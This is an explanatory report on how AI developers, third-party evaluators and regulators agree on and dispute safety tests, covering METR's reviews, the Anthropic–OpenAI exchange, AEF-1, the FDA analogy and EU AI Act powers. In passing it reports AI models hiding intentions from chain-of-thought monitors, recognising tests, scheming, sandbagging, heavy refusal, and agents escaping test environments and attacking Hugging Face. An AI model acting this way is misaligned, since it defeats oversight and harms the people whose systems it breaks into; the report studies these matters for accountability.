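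OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication, and it asked for one substantial change. METR had compared the published paper on the retraining experiments with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR removed the comparison and disclosed the removal. It said its conclusions had not changed, but the removed passage was about OpenAI's response on thresholds, the one urgent matter that remained partly unresolved.

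### A question that changed Anthropic's answer

Anthropic and METR tried out itemised review between August and October 2025, on a report about the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the organisations using them. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some issues in the final version were new, so the totals do not show how many Anthropic resolved, but METR confirmed that Anthropic had dealt with many of its earlier points.

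METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions behind the safety argument, several of them about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor its reasoning will then learn less about its goals. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details, which may have been its most productive contribution. Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

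METR also checked Anthropic's redactions, which readers could not do themselves. It had read the full text and said publicly that it thought the company had reasonable grounds for what it removed, mostly technical details of how it trained its models. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the hidden information about differences between models, and Anthropic added more detail to the public version.

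METR was less able to verify Anthropic's answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. It also could not directly check the company's estimates of how much more computing power had been used to train Opus 4 than to train earlier models.

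One of the three significant issues still unresolved at the end of the review was evaluation awareness. METR thought Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The itemised review recorded this disagreement, but settling it would have required better tests. METR raised the issue again five months later in its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

### Decisions that stay with the developer

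In all three cases, the reviewer worked within limits that the developer had set or agreed to. METR's 2026 review covered only automated research, and the most serious known problem with Anthropic's February report was in a part that METR did not review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the problem in its next risk report, in August. For 11 months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not worked on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic had not considered those platforms in February. In the August report, it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

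A reviewer who checks a written argument can easily miss a danger that isn't in it. METR's checklist helps a little, because it includes a question about whether the developer knows of anything else that researchers would consider essential. But a developer cannot report a fault it has not found. METR has since arranged employee-like access at Anthropic, which may give it a better chance of finding such faults itself.

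The August report also addressed a question that METR had raised. Anthropic said that its research was now significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, because its models wrote most of its code. The size of this speedup is closer to what METR wanted to know than whether a model could replace a junior researcher. METR's review may have encouraged the change in focus, but Anthropic also had growing evidence of acceleration, and its older tests no longer detected improvements.

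Anthropic did not have to get an outside review of the August report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could demand an external audit but had not done so, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5, one of its own models, check the draft against internal documents and messages. The model produced three criticisms in 24 minutes. Anthropic called them fair and said two deserved a fuller response, but it published the report without one. A company's own model can search far more internal material than METR saw, but its review is not independent.

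A developer and a reviewer could strengthen the process by agreeing at the start on what each grade will lead to. A minor issue might need only a written reply. The developer might have to correct a significant issue, or explain publicly why it will not, before its next risk report. A critical issue might prevent it from relying on the disputed argument to release a model or keep using one internally. Under METR's definitions, none of these rules would have delayed Opus 4.6, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion. But they would have required Anthropic to say whether it planned to change the survey.

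The stakes would also make the two sides argue harder about the grades. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to resist a critical grade, and METR might have hesitated to give one. They could name someone in advance to decide disputed grades, such as a statistician who works for neither.

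## How do several developers agree on a shared test?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered only Anthropic's arguments, so they could not show whether a rival's model was more dangerous. To compare models fairly, developers would have to accept the same test. Each has a reason to prefer a test that suits its own model, and none wants to show competitors how its systems work. So far, developers have swapped tests, let one evaluator examine several companies, and worked on common benchmarks through a consortium.

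### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Each company loosened some of the filters outside its models so that they would not block the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and a parallel report by OpenAI (2025) covers its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

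Anthropic mainly used an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the replies. Bowman and colleagues found no severe misalignment in any model but saw worrying behaviour in all of them. Overall, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

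OpenAI tested whether models followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), made up facts, or schemed. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following the developer's instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well. In the tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and gave more false answers. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least often.

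Both companies warned against treating these results as exact comparisons, and their reports contain good reasons not to. Anthropic had built its harness for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the harness's tools in about 6% of conversations, and the harness discarded their private reasoning between turns. OpenAI complained about the same fault in ARC-AGI-3 a year later. In a test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well each model could work in the harness.

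OpenAI's tests had the opposite problem, because its human testers had written the prompts for one test by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. The company then replayed them to Claude, which may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The companies also ran Claude differently. Anthropic's automated auditor tested it without extended reasoning, while OpenAI usually left reasoning on.

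Scoring was also a problem. OpenAI ran a jailbreak test with 60 questions, each in about 20 versions, and an automated grader rated the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves, they concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. One prompt asked how a landlord could disguise prejudice against tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria such as income and rental history, and the grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic's own tools also gave conflicting results. A second automated auditor, which planned its own investigations, did not find o3 any better than the Claude 4 models.

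The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings, but they did not design a test together. In an adversarial collaboration, they would have agreed in advance on the questions, the harness, the scoring and what each result would mean. For example, each company could have set up its own model in the harness, and testers could have spent equal time attacking both companies' models before choosing the prompts. A grader that neither company had built could have scored the answers.

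One advantage of swapping tests over designing them jointly is that neither company had to agree to the other's questions. OpenAI said it benefited from seeing its models in situations outside its usual priorities, such as Anthropic's tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Both companies also published results that favoured their rival.

Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought developers could reach more people by releasing their test materials publicly. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standardised harnesses for future rounds.

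### One evaluator examines four companies

METR tried a different arrangement between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it assessed risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited chains of thought. They also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. The companies did not have to test one another or agree on a common harness.

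METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what unpublished information of its own METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report and sent the companies a draft one week before planned publication. The companies could comment, and METR made minor corrections and additions, but METR did not need their approval. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

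METR alone judged which redactions were important. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that it had removed some interesting supporting details without mentioning each one. METR also let companies leave the exercise silently before approving the use of their information, so readers cannot tell whether another company started and dropped out.

METR made further concessions to protect its relationships with the companies. It resisted redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is less useful to a regulator or customer who wants to know which company is safest. But METR disclosed all these concessions, and it had more access and editorial freedom than in its earlier work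 with developers. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

| | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | METR and four companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the tests? | Each company designed its own | METR designed the assessment |
| Who ran them? | Each company tested the other's models and its own | METR |
| Who could object? | Each company saw the other's results before publication | Each company could withhold information, comment on the draft or leave |
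| What did the public see? | Two reports, with scores and sample conversations | One report on all four companies |

### Writing a test in a consortium

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, has gone further towards joint design. For its safety benchmark, AILuminate, working groups of companies and academics had to agree on definitions of hazards, a set of hidden prompts and a grading method. Each decision can favour some members over others. For example, a company whose chatbot gives health advice may want a narrow definition of dangerous medical advice. Keeping the prompts hidden makes it harder for members to train their models on them. If a group grades models only against one another, the best model may still be unsafe.

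MLCommons (2025) describes how it began work on another subject, the reliability of AI agents. It and four partners brought together 34 organisations and asked which evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch a hypothetical agent in 2026. The agent could take limited actions, such as placing an order or issuing a refund.

Starting from a decision is sensible, since people who define safety differently may still want the same evidence. A seller has good reason to want a strict test, because it loses its own money when an agent issues a wrong refund. But developers may find it harder to agree on a strict test for whether a model helps someone make a weapon, because other people would suffer most of the harm.

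The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, is involved in a working group on biological evaluations. A project overview (NTI, 2026) lists making results comparable as the first of four lines of work. It defines a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure, where the system includes the model, its prompts and settings, the harness, the tools and the safeguards. Two evaluators who report different scores could use this definition to check whether they tested the same system in the same way. The group's output draws only on lawfully public information and general discussion that gives no operational detail. This reduces the risk of spreading dangerous knowledge but prevents the group from settling disputes that depend on a company's confidential results.

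### AEF-1, the evaluators' minimum conditions

Third-party evaluators have also tried to agree on common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 organisations, published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the forum. Defining independence became more pressing in September 2026, when executives of six technology companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that evaluators still had no uniform set of rules.

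SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, meets it partly through practices described in the first section, such as asking for models without safety filters and refusing payment that depends on its findings. It also does the following under the standard's five headings:

- On access, it tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and tells readers if its access was insufficient.
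- On conflicts of interest, it discloses who paid for the work and does not let developers control it through funding or management.
- On autonomy, it lets developers read its report beforehand to identify confidential business information, but keeps control of the analysis.
- On transparency, it reports its tests, harness, settings and results, the versions it tested and how long it had them.
- On sensitive information, it withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers cannot remove results because they are unfavourable, and SecureBio says whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

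Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard, so a developer that disagrees with it can offer less access than it calls for. SecureBio had adopted AEF-1 and still got only four days of access to GPT-6 Astra.

Some critics think the standard is too weak on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist question on employment covers only evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It leaves out someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating a job there. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still correctly answered "No" to the employment question.

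METR disclosed the job talks itself, and his source for them is the disclosures section of its assessment. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could reasonably cover a job offer. But a specific question would be better, because evaluators may disagree about what is relevant, and readers could check the answer more easily.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. A competitor might benefit from a harsh report. The AI Evaluator Forum has since taken a stricter position on evaluators who work inside companies. Its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs.

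In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members have overlapping staff and depend on related charitable funders. If he is right, agreement among all 12 is weaker evidence than it appears, since organisations with similar backgrounds may overlook the same problems. He does not show that these connections changed any particular finding.

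### What OpenAI thinks a report should state

OpenAI's proposals for third-party evaluations are more about the report than the evaluator. OpenAI wants evaluators to state which claim a test supports and to choose a harness that suits that claim.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an ability | The strongest setup that a capable user could realistically have | The elicitation, the tools, the budget and why the setup is realistic |
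| One model outperforms another | The same harness for both, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with equal tasks, scoring and budgets | The costs and the known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand attack | A setup for the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards that were on, the attack method and the effort allowed |

If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report that score as a lower bound. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success when a user can try repeatedly. If a model completes a harmful task in only 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, an attacker would pay an average of $200 per success, so the low success rate would give little protection.

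The report should also say how the evaluator checked for problems that distort scores. A model may cheat, refuse to answer, deliberately do badly, or already know the questions from its training, and some tasks may be impossible to complete. Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by letting it know that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison samples. A report that gave only the correct answers would have left out this reason for caution.

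Published results often omit settings needed to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so outsiders can rarely check one organisation's score against another's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general and may not apply equally to safety evaluations.

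OpenAI's proposals would have helped readers interpret its exchange with Anthropic. But that exchange was mainly about models' tendency to misbehave, and OpenAI says its proposals do not settle how to evaluate that. OpenAI also allows evaluators to omit details for security or confidentiality.

The choice of harness is still disputed. OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex's open-source version as a possible shared harness for comparing companies. A competitor could reasonably object, since OpenAI's models performed badly in Anthropic's harness in 2025. A fixed set of harnesses, including one from each developer, would be fairer.

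### Does consensus weaken a test?

A group that needs everyone's consent may end up dropping whatever any member dislikes. Suppose four developers draft a test with 20 dangerous tasks and each removes two, with no overlap, leaving 12. One company's model can complete five of the original 20. That company removes two of those five, and its rivals happen to remove two more of them. The model can complete only one of the remaining 12 tasks, so its score falls from 25% to about 8% even though its capabilities haven't changed.

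There is some evidence that developers' agreements do become weaker in this way. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies use them "where appropriate". This wording leaves each company a lot of freedom, though it does not prove that any member demanded it. METR's exercise is better evidence, because METR said its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the silent exit option and its decisions about redactions.

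Other evidence points the other way. The four companies that worked with METR gave up the right to approve the public report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* drew on advice from 23 experts, including some from AI companies, but still requires developers to disclose whether they set their thresholds before seeing the data. OpenAI's proposals call for strong elicitation, which can make its own models look more dangerous.

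The power to block seems to matter more than how many companies are involved. STREAM's researchers could take advice from developers without needing their consent. METR could publish without approval, but each company could still withhold its information or leave, and METR made concessions on those points. A group writing a shared test could therefore let members add tasks but not remove them. If a member thinks a task is unfair, the group could publish the objection beside the result. The international network of government testers did something similar with its list of open questions, after a 2025 meeting in San Diego that UK AISI describes as an effort to build consensus.

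Members can also do more than a minimum standard requires. SecureBio, for example, goes beyond AEF-1 by forbidding developers to train on its tests and by publishing corrections if it finds errors or changes its opinion. But a developer that can choose its evaluator may prefer one that meets only the minimum. A regulator or large customer could prevent this by specifying, before the developer chooses, which stricter practices it expects.

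## What part do government technical staff play in agreeing on a test?

Drug companies can ask their regulator to agree to a trial's design before running it. In the United States, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comment on the design within a fixed time. If they accept it, the agency cannot later object to the main points unless a serious scientific problem comes up. Governments have so far offered AI developers much looser arrangements.

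### How a company and the FDA agree on a trial

The FDA calls its procedure special protocol assessment. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) gives the steps:

1. The company meets FDA staff to discuss the trial and identify the questions about its design that need an answer.
2. It submits the complete design, including the statistical analysis, before the trial starts. A trial already under way does not qualify.
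3. The FDA has 45 days to reply. Its staff can raise easily corrected faults with the company during that time. If the company sends substantial revisions, the 45 days start again. The FDA may also take longer if it needs advice from outside experts.
4. The FDA sends a letter that either accepts the design or explains why it does not. A refusal can still list the points on which the two sides agree.

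After a refusal, the company can revise the design, ask for another meeting or run the trial anyway. The FDA will still review the results if the company later applies to sell the drug.

An agreement covers the most important choices, such as who can join the trial, the dose, the outcomes and the planned analysis, but not every detail. It does not guarantee approval, because the FDA judges the whole application later. Once the trial has begun, the agreement can change only if the company consents in writing or the head of the reviewing division finds a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. The issue might be new evidence against the chosen outcome, a new safety concern, or false information from the company. The FDA is also no longer bound if the company departs from the agreed design.

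Before withdrawing an agreement, the FDA must explain its reasons in writing and offer a meeting. The company can meet the agency again after the decision and then appeal to more senior officials.

Under a similar procedure for the invented laboratory test, government biologists could have told the developer before anyone recruited novices that its proxy task left out the hardest step and that 60 people were too few. The developer could not then have complained that the government had changed the rules after seeing the result. But the FDA makes these agreements with companies, and its outside advisers generally discuss the designs in private. So under such a procedure, an independent critic of the laboratory test would have to rely on the government's scientists to raise the right objections.

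### An agreement that the FDA withdrew

The drug company Amarin had an agreement with the FDA for a trial of Vascepa, a drug derived from fish oil. The trial, called ANCHOR, measured whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in people already taking statins. Triglycerides were a substitute measure, much like a proxy task in an AI evaluation, because the purpose of treatment was to prevent heart attacks and similar events.

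ANCHOR met its goal by showing that Vascepa significantly lowered triglycerides. But between 2010 and 2013, three trials of other drugs cast doubt on using triglycerides as a substitute for measuring heart attacks and similar events. Rosebraugh (2015) gave a court the FDA's account in *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*. The other drugs had also lowered triglycerides in people taking statins, but they had not significantly reduced heart attacks and similar events. The largest trial had 25,673 patients, so it probably would have detected a worthwhile benefit.

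In October 2013 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it should approve Vascepa for this wider group. They voted 9 to 2 that it should not do so until Amarin had finished a larger trial that directly counted heart attacks and similar events. The FDA then withdrew the ANCHOR agreement. It refused Amarin's request to reconsider, and two appeals within the agency failed.

Amarin argued in a lawsuit that the FDA did not dispute the success of its ANCHOR trial, and that treatment guidelines linked high triglycerides to heart disease. The company accepted that nobody had definitively shown that lowering triglycerides reduced the risk. Both sides agreed on the trial's results but disagreed about whether lower triglycerides still indicated a lower risk of heart disease, as they had assumed when they chose that measure.

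The larger trial later found that Vascepa reduced heart attacks and similar events, and BioWorld reported that the FDA had broadened the drug's label in December 2019. The drug may protect the heart other than by lowering triglycerides, so this result does not show that triglycerides were a good substitute.

Such withdrawals are rare. The FDA had made more than 1,000 agreements by the end of 2016 and withdrawn fewer than 1% of them. Rosebraugh gave a slightly different count of ten withdrawals out of about 1,000 agreements over seven years. A company can therefore rely on an agreement when it plans an expensive trial, but the FDA does not have to approve a drug based on a measure it no longer trusts.

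### What the UK and US institutes negotiate

The FDA has a strong position because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval. UK AISI has no such power, so it has to negotiate with developers for access, time and information. Before and during testing, it holds technical discussions with the developer's staff, who can explain how to get the best performance from the model and share internal results that the institute uses to calibrate its own.

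The institute designs its own tests. In 2024 UK AISI described a pilot approach with three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level leads to the next:

| Level | Main methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | One to two weeks, including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards and some expert testing | One to two weeks |
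| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming and possibly trials with people | Several weeks |

A developer that knows about these levels in advance can plan for them and has less reason to complain when the institute asks for more time. But the levels help only if the developer makes the model available early enough. SecureBio's four days with Astra might have been enough to run some automated tests, though probably not to check and report the results.

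UK AISI also wrote that it and the developers needed a shared framework for thresholds and for what a developer should do when a model crosses one. Without such a framework, the two sides can agree on a score and still disagree about whether the model needs stronger safeguards. The institute can give its findings to the developer and to the rest of government, but the developer decides what to do about them.

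The United States has similar arrangements. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated earlier agreements, were also taking part. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with weaker safeguards or none. According to NIST, specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may use classified information.

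These agreements are voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the center lacked permanent legal standing and that bills to grant it had not passed. NIST's announcement described no procedure for resolving disagreements over a test. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had withheld key documents about its wider voluntary testing framework from a nonprofit that had sued for them.

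The center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has helped design at least one test with a company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The center's partner was Scale AI, which builds tests for businesses and governments. The government chose chemistry as the subject, experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

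Scale ran the test on about 30 models. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The partners keep the questions private. Scale's head of policy said the government should interpret the results and make any policy decisions.

DualChem shows that government staff and a company can divide the work of writing a test. But Scale and the center were not opponents in a dispute. A developer whose model did badly could still object to the experts' ratings of how dangerous each question was, and would find those ratings hard to check while the questions were secret.

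### What the international network agreed

Government institutes may also disagree with one another about how to run a test. The international network includes testers from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to make up facts, and its performance in several languages. Anyone could download that model, so the testers did not have to negotiate access with Meta. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents. The members used these exercises mainly to improve their methods and did not certify any model as safe.

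The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members had agreed on by the end of a 2025 meeting. Evaluators should specify what a test is for before they develop it. That purpose should determine whether they try to elicit the model's best performance or test how it behaves in ordinary use. They should also check records of what the model did for faults in the test, and report how uncertain the result is. They should consider several languages, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another.

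Canada's industry department, ISED, later illustrated the point about uncertainty in *What information should AI evaluators share?* If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Ten governments had endorsed taking this uncertainty into account. Their agreement is useful in a dispute because a developer that ignored the uncertainty in its result would be departing from an endorsed practice.

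Members left harder questions open. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also had not agreed on which measures to prioritise when money and staff are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

The question about risk models matters most for thresholds. In the laboratory test, the two sides could follow every agreed practice and still dispute whether a 15-point gap was dangerous. To settle that, they would need to agree on who might attempt an attack, what currently stops them, and how much a higher success rate would help them.

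### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate developers of general-purpose models, rather than only ask them to cooperate. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and other information from a developer. The Commission can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Before sending a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a structured dialogue, in which the developer explains what it has done.

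If the European Commission lacks the information to judge whether the company is complying, it can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also do this to investigate a serious risk across the EU, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and fine a developer that refuses access. Before an evaluation, the AI Office can hold another structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

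These dialogues resemble the meeting a drug company has with the FDA before submitting a trial design. A developer could use one to find out whether the Commission's staff considered its proxy task too easy. But the Act does not make the discussion a binding agreement about the test, so the Commission could still object to the task later.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation that came into force on 10 August 2026 covers technical access, the choice of independent experts and the handling of confidential information. It also lets a company see the Commission's file and comment on preliminary findings in proceedings that could end in a fine. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would let the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. With that access, evaluators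 could try a stronger harness or further training instead of accepting the developer's setup.

The Commission therefore chooses the method in an Article 92 evaluation. The developer can argue against it and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, but it cannot veto the test.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers developers' own tests, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to test their models rigorously for the most serious risks and to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one.

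Both exceptions could cause arguments. There is still no settled definition of a "similar" model, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to interpret "similar" broadly. It also matters who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop to help develop requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence. Clear requirements would make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

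### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Claude Mythos. UK AISI had already tested Mythos, although it had no legal power over Anthropic. Companies may be more willing to give access to a tester that cannot fine them.

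The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. In July, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had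 been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An information request has limited value in those cases because the company does not have the information.

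In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources said the Commission had asked about the incidents in October, not November. Officially, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not yet used its Article 92 power to evaluate either company's models.

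The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. It exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and these incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The outcome could determine whether the Commission can intervene before release, when settling a disagreement about a test is most useful.

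The Commission is also preparing to do more testing itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure environments for examining the most advanced models. The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Companies and campaigners have a separate advisory forum, which elected one co-chair from each side in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The forum lets critics comment on the Commission's work, but it does not rule on disputed tests.

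### State laws in California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including their thresholds and their use of outside assessors, but lets them choose the method. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law or failing to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

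A court could therefore decide whether a developer had run the test it promised. If the developer in the laboratory example had promised a 60-person trial and run it, a critic who wanted 280 people would have no obvious case under the Act.

An audit law like the one in Illinois brings in an outside auditor, but one who only confirms that a developer followed its own plan cannot settle a dispute about the testing method. If the auditor can reject the plan's tests as inadequate, the developer will want to know who hears its objections.

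Who chooses the auditor also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have selected. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. That body could also keep a list of people qualified to decide disputes between auditors and developers, though their decisions would be binding only under a legal mandate or a contract.

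| Arrangement | Who chooses the method? | Who decides a dispute about it? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA special protocol assessment | The company proposes it, and the FDA accepts or refuses | The FDA, with appeals to senior officials |
| UK and US institutes | The institute, for its own tests | Nobody, and the developer decides whether to act on the result |
| EU, developer's own tests | The developer, within the Act and any code it has signed | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
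| EU, Article 92 evaluation | The Commission | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| California | The developer | A court, but only on whether the developer obeyed the Act and its own framework |

### Should a regulator commit itself to a test?

An agreement made in advance discourages both sides from changing their standards after a result. It also lets a drug developer pay for a large trial without worrying that the regulator will reject the design. But a drug's chemical composition stays the same during a trial, whereas an AI developer may change its model several times a year.

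Suppose a regulator agrees in January that novices in the laboratory test will use a plain chat window. In June the developer adds a feature that monitors the bench through a phone camera and corrects mistakes as they happen. Novices using the chat window succeed 4 percentage points more often than those using a search engine, while novices using the camera feature succeed 18 points more often. The developer has passed the agreed test, but its product is now above the 15-point threshold. If the regulator had promised to accept the January design without exceptions, it would have to accept a misleading result.

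GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differed greatly between two harnesses, so a regulator committed to a weak harness could badly underestimate a dangerous ability. The opposite can happen when a model outgrows an old test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Anthropic's research tasks, and then the developer would be the one asking to replace the test.

The FDA's exception for substantial scientific issues addresses this problem in principle, but it works slowly. About seven months passed between the third disappointing drug trial and the advisers' vote on Vascepa. An AI developer might replace its model in that time. An agreement about an AI test should therefore expire after perhaps six months, even without any of the changes that would reopen it. ISED makes the related point that overly rigid reporting standards can encourage people to game them.

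Enforcement can deal with problems that nobody thought to test for. An agreed test of biological knowledge would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. But enforcement begins only after something has gone wrong. Almost five months after that attack, the Commission was still studying the companies' answers, and OpenAI had released a more capable model.

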